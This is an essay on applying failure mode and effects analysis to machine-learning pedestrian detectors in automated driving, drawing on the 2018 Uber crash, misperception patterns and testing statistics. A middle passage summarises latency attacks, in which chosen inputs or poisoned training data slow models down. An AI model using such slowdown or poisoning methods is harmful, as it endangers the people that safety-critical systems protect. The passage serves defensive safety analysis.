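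For the emergency brake, the distance in the pattern would have to depend on speed. At 72 km/h the car needs 25 metres to stop, so a pedestrian who is still undetected at 20 metres is in great danger. At 36 km/h it needs 10²/(2 × 8) ≈ 6 metres, so the detector can still find the same person in a later picture. The picture and the detector's output could be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell how serious the miss is by looking at the detector alone.

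Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues therefore combine each pattern with a driving scenario. In one example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and it turns into the path of another car because the detector has missed that car in several pictures. The probability of such a crash is a product:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

If one drive in 100 includes such a turn, the pattern occurs in one of 10,000 such turns, and half of these cases end in a crash, then there is one crash in two million drives. Retraining the detector mainly changes how often the pattern occurs in such turns.

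The miss rate for single pictures is not enough to calculate that factor. Suppose the pattern requires five wrong pictures in a row, and one picture in ten is wrong. If rain causes the errors, they may be independent, and the probability of five in a row is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the oncoming car's shiny paint causes them, the same problem will continue from picture to picture, and the probability could be close to one in ten.

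### How long the misses have to last

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, make duration part of the failure mode. A detector that misses an obstacle once may briefly interrupt the braking, but the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the misses continue, the car eventually can't compensate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call a series of errors that leads to dangerous behaviour a hazardous error sequence. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of these sequences, for instance by the total time for which the detector misses an obstacle.

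In their worked example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The plan is to brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stop 5 metres short. In an emergency the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Whenever something interrupts the braking, the car speeds up again at 1 metre per second squared, but never beyond its original speed.

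Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated that interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, however they are distributed. The worst moment is near the end, when the car has slowed to 2.5 metres per second and is 2.5²/2 + 5 ≈ 8.1 metres from the other vehicle. In 1.97 seconds without braking, it covers about 6.9 metres and reaches 4.5 metres per second. Full braking from that speed takes about 1.25 metres, almost exactly the distance left.

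Longer interruptions can lead to worse crashes. The table gives ISO 26262 severity classes for front-seat occupants of the moving car who are wearing seat belts.

| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | – |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

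These are worst cases. In one simulated approach, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, and a single badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds would have had the same result.

An analyst still has to work out how missed pictures interrupt braking, which depends on the code between the detector and the brakes. If the controller waits for five boxes in a row, as in the accident with the lamp post, one missed picture can delay braking by much more than a tenth of a second.

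### Guidewords for perception

Analysts who do not yet know the patterns can look for them with methods such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. Engineers go through a plant pipe by pipe and apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow, asking what would happen in each case. SHARD, a method from the 1990s, uses a simplified version of these guidewords for computer systems.

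Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, returned to the original guidewords. SHARD was based on the implicit assumption that components pass each other simple data, such as single numbers, but camera images contain much more. They kept nine of the eleven guidewords and gave them new meanings. "As well as" now means detecting something that isn't there, as when a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a truck crossing the road. "Other than" means giving something the wrong label, as when a Tesla labelled the moon as an amber traffic light.

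They also added the word "intermittent", for an object that the system detects in some pictures but not in others, or whose label keeps changing. They admit that their words overlap, that several might reduce to false positives and false negatives, and that "intermittent" could count as a special case of "no". They list it anyway because they think analysts are more likely to consider a possibility when prompted to.

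### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).

The system labelled each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from the label and its earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system predicted its path without using its earlier positions.

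| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
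| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian, but at 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid braking hard for false alarms. By then, the braking it was permitted to use could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

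The system had detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and it was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact.

One can blame the classifier, presumably a trained model, because it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The system also kept detecting her until the crash, but because her label kept changing, the prediction code treated her as standing still. That code worked as its designers intended. They had also not considered people who cross away from a crosswalk, and had decided that the system should not brake hard merely to soften a collision. The system reported no failure during the trip, so whatever failed did so without a signal, in Avižienis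 and colleagues' terms.

All this is compatible with the 2017 argument, since the labels and the predicted paths were incorrect outputs. But an analyst who had reviewed the design beforehand with only the entry "wrong label" would naturally have asked what the car does if it mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle. With the entry "label keeps changing", the analyst would have asked what the prediction code does at each change, and the answer would have exposed the lost positions.

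Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate both "intermittent" and "late". They mistakenly write that the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before the impact, when its label for her was "bicycle". "Late" still fits, because the system did not recognise an emergency until that moment.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and so that it brakes as hard as permitted even when it can't avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The first change repaired the code that used the labels, and would have helped even if the labels had stayed just as unstable.

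Unstable outputs are not new, which could support treating incorrect output as a single failure mode. A loose connector on a wheel sensor can make the delivered speed jump between 72 and zero, and Avižienis and colleagues already define what a system delivers as a sequence over time. But the 2017 paper's phrase "an incorrect output for some input" directs attention to one picture at a time, and no single picture would have shown that the label was changing.

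### Right answers that come too late

A detector can also find every pedestrian and still fail because its answer arrives late. The network produces many overlapping candidate boxes, and a conventional program then removes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. This step can take much longer for some pictures than for others. If the program compares every box with every other, 100 candidates require 4,950 comparisons and 5,000 require about 12.5 million.

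*Overload* (2023) points out that researchers paid little attention to the removal of duplicate boxes because it takes almost no time on the powerful chips they use for testing. On the small computers inside devices, it takes long enough to matter. The program that follows objects from picture to picture has a similar problem. According to *SlowPerception* (2024), its running time grows with the square of the number of objects it follows, and an attacker can slow it down more easily than the removal of duplicates, because detectors limit how many boxes they pass on.

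Salay and colleagues could reply that these are slow conventional programs attached to a model, but they could not say the same of models whose own calculations vary in length. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of such models. Some networks stop after a few layers if the picture is easy. A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends the answer, so its weights help determine how long it runs. A single harmless-looking prompt has reportedly led to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

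Attackers can cause such delays through an input or by poisoning the training data. A fault in the training set can therefore make a component slow while its answers stay right. This is an exception to the claim that an ML-specific fault can only cause wrong outputs, but it is not a new kind of failure for software. Gu and colleagues compare these attacks to older ones in which a short, chosen text keeps an ordinary search program busy for a very long time.

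How much a delay matters depends on the rest of the system. If the emergency brake's camera takes ten pictures a second, the detector has 100 milliseconds for each. Suppose it normally needs 60, of which removing duplicates takes 5. If that step becomes ten times slower, the total rises to 105 milliseconds and the detector misses its deadline. If the step normally takes only 1 of the 60 milliseconds, the same slowdown raises the total to 69, and the detector still meets its deadline. Gu and colleagues add that delays can build up from one picture to the next, and that their effect depends heavily on what the system does when a result is late.

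They recommend limiting the number of items that enter a slow step, because limiting the results that leave it doesn't reduce the work. However, a limit that prevents late output can cause wrong output. If the detector keeps only the 300 highest-scoring candidate boxes, it will finish on time but may discard a box that contains a pedestrian.

### What the useful categories depend on

Conventional and ML components fail in the same broad ways: wrong content, wrong timing, halting and erratic output. For both, analysts have found "incorrect output" too vague and have divided it into more specific failure modes. So far the evidence supports the 2017 argument, provided that "incorrect output" is treated as a category of many failure modes.

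The finer categories differ a great deal, however. An analyst using Thieme and colleagues' list for the pedestrian detector would consider files of the wrong length and values of the wrong data type, but would find nothing on it about distance or how long a miss lasts. Applying an existing software checklist unchanged would therefore be a mistake.

Most of this difference comes from the task, though, not from machine learning. A detector built from hand-written rules would also miss distant people and change its labels from one picture to the next. Salay and colleagues made the related point in 2021 that the structure of their safety argument depends on what the component has to perceive, and stays the same if developers replace the component. Conversely, the trained model that estimates a battery's charge needed only the failure modes that ISO 26262 already lists for sensors. A team that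 replaced a hand-written detector with a trained one could keep most of its list of failure modes. If the team used the speed program's list for either detector, it would probably overlook the changing labels that contributed to Herzberg's death.

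## How FMEA is carried out on a neural network

An FMEA has at least one row for every part of a system, so a team analysing the pedestrian detector must first decide what its parts are. The team could write rows for the individual weights and neurons, for the whole detector as a single part, or for the steps the developers took to build it.

### Rows for weights and neurons

Engineers can write an FMEA row for a brake hose because they know what the hose is for, and in a very small network they can do the same for a neuron. The network that detects whether a coat stands out from a wall computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and outputs h₁ − 2h₂. The neuron h₁ is positive when the coat or the wall is light, and h₂ is positive only when both are. If h₂ sticks at zero, the output for a light coat against a light wall rises from 0 to 2, which wrongly indicates contrast.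 If h₁ sticks at zero, the output never rises above zero, so the network fails to detect any coat that stands out.

These rows are easy to fill in because a person chose the weights. In a trained detector, nobody has assigned a job to any neuron, and a second training run may produce neurons that respond to different things. According to Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, an industrial case study from Siemens, AI is hard to assure partly because people cannot easily divide it into functional blocks they understand. The number of rows is another obstacle. At one minute per row, one analyst would need about 83 working years to cover a network with 10 million weights.

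The effect column would be hard to fill in even with unlimited time, because the effect of one neuron's failure depends on the other neurons. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) says this makes an analytical model of such failures extremely complicated, and recommends introducing artificial faults and measuring the effect on the output.

Most networks also have more neurons than they need. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) derives limits on how many neurons a network can lose before its result suffers. Designers could in principle have left the spare neurons out, but they rarely know how few would be enough. An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so a spare neuron would get the entry "no effect", which can be misleading. Suppose a pedestrian's score is 0.9, and two neurons contribute 0.4 each. If one fails, the score drops to 0.5 and the car still brakes, but if both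 fail, it drops to 0.1 and the car doesn't brake. Covering every pair of failures in a layer of 1,000 neurons would mean checking 499,500 combinations.

In a car, the neural network normally runs as software, and *When Neurons Fail* points out that in such cases the unit that fails is the whole machine running the network. The team therefore needs ordinary hardware rows, one for the memory and one for the chip. To fill in the effect, testers can flip random bits in the weights and count how often the detector's boxes change. None of this would reveal that the detector performs poorly at night, because it does so even with every weight intact.

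### Rows for the detector's function

If an analyst treats the whole detector as one part, its failure modes are types of wrong output. Schmitt and colleagues note that Salay, Angus and Czarnecki did this in 2019, applying an FMEA to a classification model and trying it on a case from automated driving. Salay and Czarnecki also co-wrote the 2017 paper.

FMEA suits a classifier well because a classifier gives each object one of a fixed set of labels, so the analyst can list every way it can mislabel an object. With the labels pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and background, there are 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of a right label and a wrong one. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may hardly change the braking, but mistaking a pedestrian for background prevents it. With 20 labels there are 380 combinations, which most teams would have to group.

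The car industry's FMEA handbook has a more general list of seven ways in which any function can fail: no function, partial function, degraded function, intermittent function, unintended function, exceeding function and delayed function. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, adapted this list to systems that contain AI. They added "early function", mainly so that engineers would think of it and different teams would classify the same event the same way. They also distinguished numerical outputs from categorical ones. A number can exceed its limit or get gradually worse, but a category is either right or wrong, so for categories they dropped "degraded" and "exceeding" and counted a wrong category as a partial function.

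Campean and colleagues' case study is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers of cars with this feature have complained that it missed signs and that it braked harshly after detecting a limit that was too low. The recognition module outputs the speed limit, a category, and the distance to where it begins, a number. Campean and colleagues analysed the two outputs separately because one can be right while the other is wrong.

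Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h and the module correctly reads a 30 km/h sign. At a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 83 metres to slow down. The sign is 90 metres away, but the module reports 130, so the car travels about 47 metres before braking. That leaves only 43 metres, and the car passes the sign at about 55 km/h. On the extended list, this is an exceeding function for the distance, with no failure in reading the speed limit.

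The list works less well for the speed limit itself. Reading 100 as 30 makes the car brake hard, and reading 30 as 100 makes it speed, but both count as partial functions. The team would still have to separate them by the correct label and the wrong one given, as in the classifier. However, the entry "intermittent function" could have led Uber's engineers to ask what happens when a label keeps changing. Campean and colleagues call their case study a preliminary validation. It showed that engineers can fit the failures of one AI feature into the list, but it did not test whether the list helps a team find more failures.

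Before using any such list, the team has to specify what the detector should do. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement that is too vague. The team would need to add what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance one must be detected, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. The paper's FMEA-like analysis separates measures taken during design from those that work while the car is driving. For misses at night, more night pictures would be a design measure, and a radar that can trigger the brake would be a measure that works during driving. Analysts should also record anything that weakens a measure, such as a shortage of night pictures showing wheelchair users.

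### Training as a production line

Factories use a version of the method called process FMEA, in which each row covers a step in making the product, such as tightening a bolt. Schmitt and colleagues apply it to machine learning in their ML FMEA, treating the trained model as the product, on the theory that a good process yields a good model. They wanted to fill a gap in the standards, which require developers to make ML safe but give few instructions for doing so. ISO/IEC TR 5469, for instance, lists a process-level FMEA with hardly any guidance.

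Their eleven steps are requesting data, collecting it, bringing it into one store, validating it, preprocessing it, training the model, tuning it, analysing it, deploying it, validating it on new data and analysing feedback from its use. For each step they list possible failures and ways to prevent them. These are their entries for two of the steps:

| Step | What can go wrong | Suggested mitigation |
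|---|---|---|
| Requesting data | The request is incomplete, so the training set is too | Define the problem clearly |
| Requesting data | Wrong priorities lead to a biased model | Consult experts on the area of use |
| Requesting data | Late or slow requests lead to outdated data, for example from the wrong season | Specify place, season, time of day and weather |
| Preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values biases the model | Standardise data cleaning |
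| Preprocessing | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the design of features |
| Preprocessing | Poorly designed features weaken the model | Document every transformation |

In the first of these steps, the developers describe the problem they want to solve and the data they need, often for another team to collect. If they ask only for "pedestrians on city streets", the other team can meet the request with daylight pictures alone. Specifying the time of day would prevent this.

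Preprocessing turns the collected data into a form suitable for training. Developers fill in or remove missing values, scale numbers such as pixel brightness to a standard range, and design features, which are quantities calculated from the raw data. Schmitt and colleagues provide a spreadsheet template with entries already filled in. For preprocessing, the guide words "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" lead to the three problems in the table. The template lists all three as causes of the same failure mode, "insufficient data preprocessing". The heading of the failure mode column refers to the ML model, but insufficient preprocessing is a failure of the process. A team that wants to know which outputs will be wrong has to work that out and write it in the effect column.

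Some of the mitigations do not match their problems well. Documenting a transformation helps people trace a bad feature later but does not improve it. Automatic feature design does not reveal that somebody forgot to scale the pixels, whereas directly comparing the pixel values in training with those in the car would. The 2025 paper's remedy for choosing the wrong type of model is to tune the model's settings. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the presenters gave better advice, which was to return to the problem definition, document the available data, and compare two or three types of model on the same data.

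The original eleven steps also have no separate step for labelling. The batch of pictures with no boxes around wheelchair users would have to go under data validation or preprocessing, where a team could easily overlook it. The presenters were aware of this danger and described engineers who respond to a model's mistakes by asking for better training data, when the pictures are fine and the cause is systematic labelling errors.

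*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds two steps to the analysis. In "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before considering any data. "Step 5" covers constructing the right answers or reward signals from which the model learns. The usual rating scales had proved ambiguous for ML development, so the paper provides new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection. It also matches the worksheets to the requirements of several standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448.

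The 2026 paper applies the method to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. Schmitt and colleagues present these applications as illustrations of the new steps and their safety benefits, and describe the method as now "proven". The two additions are persuasive in themselves because they fill gaps that would matter in almost any project. But the illustrations do not show how many of the same problems an experienced team would have found without the template.

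### Two linked rows for the pedestrian detector

The approaches can be used together because a failure in the development process can cause the component to fail. The table shows one row from each approach for the emergency brake, with illustrative ratings.

| Column | Component row | Process row |
|---|---|---|
| Part or step | Pedestrian detector | Requesting data |
| Function | Deliver a box for every pedestrian ahead | Ask for pictures that match the conditions in which the car will drive |
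| Failure mode | No box for a pedestrian at night | Request for too few night pictures |
| Cause | Too few night pictures in the training set | Team reused a request written for a daytime feature |
| Effect | Car brakes too late or not at all | Detector misses pedestrians at night |
| Existing check | Overall miss rate on 10,000 test pedestrians | One colleague reads the request |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
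| Occurrence | 5 | 4 |
| Detection | 8 | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 | 10 × 4 × 7 = 280 |

The process row's failure mode leads directly to the cause in the component row, and the process row's effect is the component row's failure mode. The presenters at the virtual event explained that in such a structure, severity passes down from the system and occurrence passes up from the causes. The process row therefore has a severity of 10, even though the immediate result of a bad request is only a poor set of pictures. The component row has a slightly higher occurrence rating because night pictures can also go missing later, for example if the collection team prefers to work by day or a program discards dark pictures as defective.

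The detection rating is 8 because, as with wheelchair users, an overall miss rate of 2% in the test can hide a much higher rate at night, say 10%. If the team reports the night rate separately, it might lower the detection rating to 2 and the risk priority number to 10 × 5 × 2 = 100.

For the process row, the team could require the share of night pictures to be at least as high as the share of driving the car will do at night, and have a program count the night pictures. With a detection rating of 2, the product falls to 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. This check can catch the problem before anyone collects a picture, while the night test works only after the company has paid for collection, labelling and training. But the night test also catches shortages that arise later, so the team should keep both.

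The two rows describe the same danger at different stages, so the component row's higher risk priority number (400, against 280) does not show that it is the more urgent problem. Sorting hundreds of rows from both tables by this number would mix causes with their effects.

### Which cells can rest on evidence

For some cells, the team can calculate or measure the answer. For others, it has to rely on judgement, at least at first.

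| Cell | Component row | Process row |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Calculated braking distance and impact speed | Taken from the component row |
| Cause | Judgement, then retraining with more night pictures | Judgement, then a check of how the team wrote the request |
| Occurrence | Judgement about the cause; the night miss rate measures only the failure | Judgement, unless the company has records of many requests |
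| Detection | Trial with a deliberately poor training set | Trial with deliberately poor requests |

The link between cause and effect is weaker in a neural network than in a factory. If a worker leaves out the only bolt in a bracket, the bracket comes loose, but nobody can say in advance how many pedestrians a detector will miss because its training data lacks 10,000 night pictures. The team can add the pictures, retrain the model several times and compare the miss rates. If the night miss rate falls from 10% to 4%, the shortage explains much of the problem. The remaining misses may have another cause, such as a camera that captures too little light, and would need a separate row in the FMEA table.

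The team can also use data from the road to estimate how often the detector fails at night. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method for components in shadow mode, in which a model processes real data without influencing the car. The method treats each observation as a success or a failure and updates an estimated failure probability for each situation, along with its uncertainty. In a simple version of this calculation, the analyst starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely. If the detector then finds all of 20 pedestrians in snow at night, the estimated miss rate is 1/22, or about 4.5%, but rates of up to about 13% remain plausible. The estimate in the cell for a rare situation may therefore be too uncertain to help the team much.

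Detection ratings for the process are perhaps the easiest to improve. A manager could mix 20 faulty data requests in with the normal ones and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject six, the review catches about 30% of such faults. Probably few teams do this, but it costs far less than training a model.

### Objections to using FMEA on machine learning

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. Khlaaf objects that FMEA presumes parts with known functions and measured rates of random failure, and that it misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Both objections are familiar from conventional software. Khlaaf adds that such techniques already have limitations for conventional software, and that ML models are more complex and less predictable. Khlaaf recommends starting from a risk assessment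 of the whole system and its operating conditions.

This argument is strong against rows for weights, but weaker against the other kinds of row. "Misses a pedestrian at night" and "asks for too few night pictures" describe functions that people can specify, and neither row assumes random failure. There is also less disagreement about the wider framework than it first appears. Khlaaf accepts that engineers can use FMEA inside a more general risk assessment. Torc's presenters insisted that their method does not replace a hazard analysis and cannot find every unknown problem. The 2026 version starts with system-level hazard analysis.

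Khlaaf's objection does apply to one suggestion made at the same event. When somebody asked how to judge whether a mitigation is rigorous enough, a presenter proposed starting from a hardware-style target of 10 FIT (ten failures per billion hours) and calculating how reliably a team must check, say, a thousand images. The presenter said the numbers were invented, but the method has a problem whatever the numbers are. If a check of 1,000 randomly chosen images finds no wrong label, up to about 0.3% of the labels in the full set could still be wrong. To convert that error rate into failures per hour, the team would have to know how each wrong label changes the model and how often the car meets the affected situations, and no formula supplies either.

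FMEA can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to ML. *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Perreault and Gallegos, 2026) examines systemic failures in its use on complex designs, more than 70 years after the method originated in the US Department of Defense. A busy team can accept entries without asking whether they fit the project, a familiar problem that a long template filled in by someone else could make worse.

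### Whether the method finds problems that other reviews miss

There seems to be no published study of whether FMEA finds more faults in a trained component, or finds them faster, than an ordinary design review. A fair test would give several teams the same ML project, with known faults in its data, training and deployment. Some teams would use FMEA and others an ordinary design review, and the researchers would compare how many faults each team found and how long it took. *Beyond the ML Model* is the closest study, but it compares FMEA with STPA, another structured method, so it doesn't show how either compares with an ordinary review.

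Schmitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the method still lacked a proof of concept. By the time of the virtual event that June, Torc had been applying it to one of its own models for several months. The presenters invited other companies to join a group that would compare experiences and publish the results, and they put the template on GitHub for anyone to change.

Most of the evidence so far comes from people with a stake in the methods. Campean and colleagues are academics who validated their own list. Salay and Czarnecki, who worked on the classifier FMEA, also developed the misperception patterns at the University of Waterloo with engineers from the car-parts maker DENSO. The ML FMEA comes mainly from Torc, which builds self-driving trucks, and TÜV Rheinland, which assesses the safety of other companies' products. Torc (2025) promotes the method on its website and reports enthusiasm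 from carmakers and members of standards committees. An independent comparison would be most useful before a standard adopts the template, because many companies will then have to fill it in.

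## Whether wrong outputs can be predicted, counted and repaired in the same way

A hand-written detector and a trained one may share a failure mode, such as outputting no box for a pedestrian, but how likely the failure is, how it can be detected and how it can be fixed could differ. If they differ a lot, Salay and colleagues were wrong to conclude in 2017 that the failure analysis can stay as it is.

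### Systematic or random

Engineers estimate a rate for random hardware failures and keep it below a limit. For systematic failures, including those of conventional software, they usually rely on strict development rules instead.

In a 2019 thread titled *Failure Modes in ML*, members of a system safety mailing list discussed how to classify mispredictions. Jones (2019) saw nothing new, since trained models "are essentially programs" and programs do not always behave as people want. Hunter (2019) thought it was too early to classify mispredictions as systematic failures, but saw a strong resemblance. Under the general safety standard IEC 61508, a failure is systematic if it is related in a deterministic way to a certain cause, and for a trained model Hunter looked for that cause in the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin (2019) questioned whether the relation is deterministic,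 since networks calculate with trillions of rounded numbers and Ladkin doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding.

Ladkin's point shows that mispredictions are hard to calculate in advance, not that they are random. If the detector processes the same picture twice on the same chip and adds the numbers in the same order, it gives the same score. Rounding matters only for the few pedestrians whose score is very close to the threshold.

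Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, treat mispredictions as random failures. They argue that a trained model adds random dangerous failures that come from the software itself, which they call a "key difference" from conventional systems. Some of the failures that a standard allows for hardware must therefore be allotted to the model.

They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. At the lowest of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, a system may fail on at most one in ten of the occasions when it is needed. Braband and Schäbe divide this allowance of 0.1 as follows:

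| Share of the allowance | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Hardware failures |
| 0.025 | Wrong classifications, calculated with pessimistic values for what the model learned from its samples |
| 0.025 | The chance that even these values are not pessimistic enough |

At the highest level, the total allowance is 0.0001. Even the toy example needs fairly complicated mathematics. The calculation works only because Braband and Schäbe assume they know the true distribution of the measured number, and nobody knows the equivalent distribution for street pictures.

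They agree with the 2017 argument on one point. They decide which safety level a system needs by treating it as a black box and using the same method whether or not it contains AI.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. As the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive more or less at random, so its wrong outputs do too. The same applies to the detector, whose output for the grey coat at dusk is fixed once training ends, though nobody knows when the car will encounter it. The "key difference" is therefore mostly one of practice. Engineers quantify the failures of a trained model but usually decline to do so for a program.

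### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the emergency brake may fail to respond to at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the team wants to show this by testing. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the probability is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

The team therefore needs 30,000 encounters with pedestrians and no failure. A single failure along the way raises the number to about 47,000.

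The tests must be independent, but pictures from the same film are not. At ten pictures a second, 30,000 pictures are only 50 minutes of driving and may show a few dozen people. The test encounters must also resemble those the car will have in use. Suppose the team tests only in summer. In winter, 5% of the pedestrians are in falling snow, where the system fails 1% of the time. Snow alone then causes 5 failures per 10,000 pedestrians, five times the limit, even though the summer test was carried out perfectly. Schäbe (2025) writes in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* that reducing systematic failures also helps to keep a probability calculation valid when conditions change.

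Conventional software has the same weakness, since the speed program could pass 30,000 tests that didn't include a sensor restart. Code coverage would show the untested branch in that program, but it couldn't show that a neural network was never tested on snow, because the network has no branch for snow.

For either kind of component, the number of tests needed soon becomes impossible as the permitted failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli considered systems, such as flight controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Waiting for the first failure of a system that just meets this target would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To accept a system because it has worked well in use, Braband and Schäbe require 3 million failure-free hours at the lowest safety integrity level (SIL) and 300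 million hours, or about 34,000 years for one machine, at the highest.

Engineers who cannot test a program for long enough can sometimes prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Butler and Finelli name this method, formal verification, as an alternative to running several versions of a program. Engineers could use it to prove that a program computes y = 3.6x correctly. The detector has no complete specification to verify it against, so its developers depend far more on tests.

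### How BMW reduced the amount of testing

BMW faced this problem with a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) estimate the failure rates of the parts and use simulations to calculate the risk for the whole car from these rates. They use the name "Approval Trap" for building the car first and then measuring its failure rate on the road, which would take a large fleet and many years.

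Werling and colleagues give a simplified example that is close to the emergency brake. A camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Before seeing the data, Werling and colleagues treat every miss rate as equally likely, which gives estimates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the calculation needs 99% less data.

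Werling and colleagues found that these statistical methods work largely the same way whether or not a component uses machine learning, although a trained model needs extra care. Like Salay and Czarnecki, they object that ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for perception. BMW's approach therefore supports using the same failure analysis for both kinds of component, but that analysis includes failure rates, which the usual analysis of software lacks.

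### Right once and right every time

Wrong outputs are hard to count partly because the error rate depends on what a test counts as correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

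Some of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. The questions also don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Even so, the best models solved every group at least once, so they could solve them, but not reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

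The pedestrian detector has frozen weights and, unlike a language model, gives the same output each time it is run on the same picture. But how it handles slightly different pictures matters a great deal, because a person walking towards the car appears in dozens of them.

Ordinary programs can fail just as irregularly. In an experiment with student programmers, one program used the wrong index to look up a coordinate and so calculated with the wrong point. This mistake made it fail on only 1,297 of a million tests. Once developers find the wrong index, however, they can work out which inputs it affects, whereas for a misprediction they usually have to try variants of the input one by one.

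### Whether a second component helps

Engineers often guard against a failure by adding a second component. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each detector has a miss probability of p = 0.001 and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the probability that both miss is about 0.0003, or 1 in 3,300. The second detector then catches about 70% of the first one's misses, though the team may have expected 99.9%. Two copies of the same model on the same camera have a correlation of 1, so the second copy catches none of the first one's misses.

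BMW's example is just as sensitive to correlation. If the misses of the two weaker sensors had a correlation of 0.3, both would miss the same pedestrian about once in 1,400 encounters, more than 60 times the calculated risk of all three missing. Werling and colleagues assume independence because the three sensors work on different physical principles, but only for a first analysis. Their framework also includes a separate analysis of dependence.

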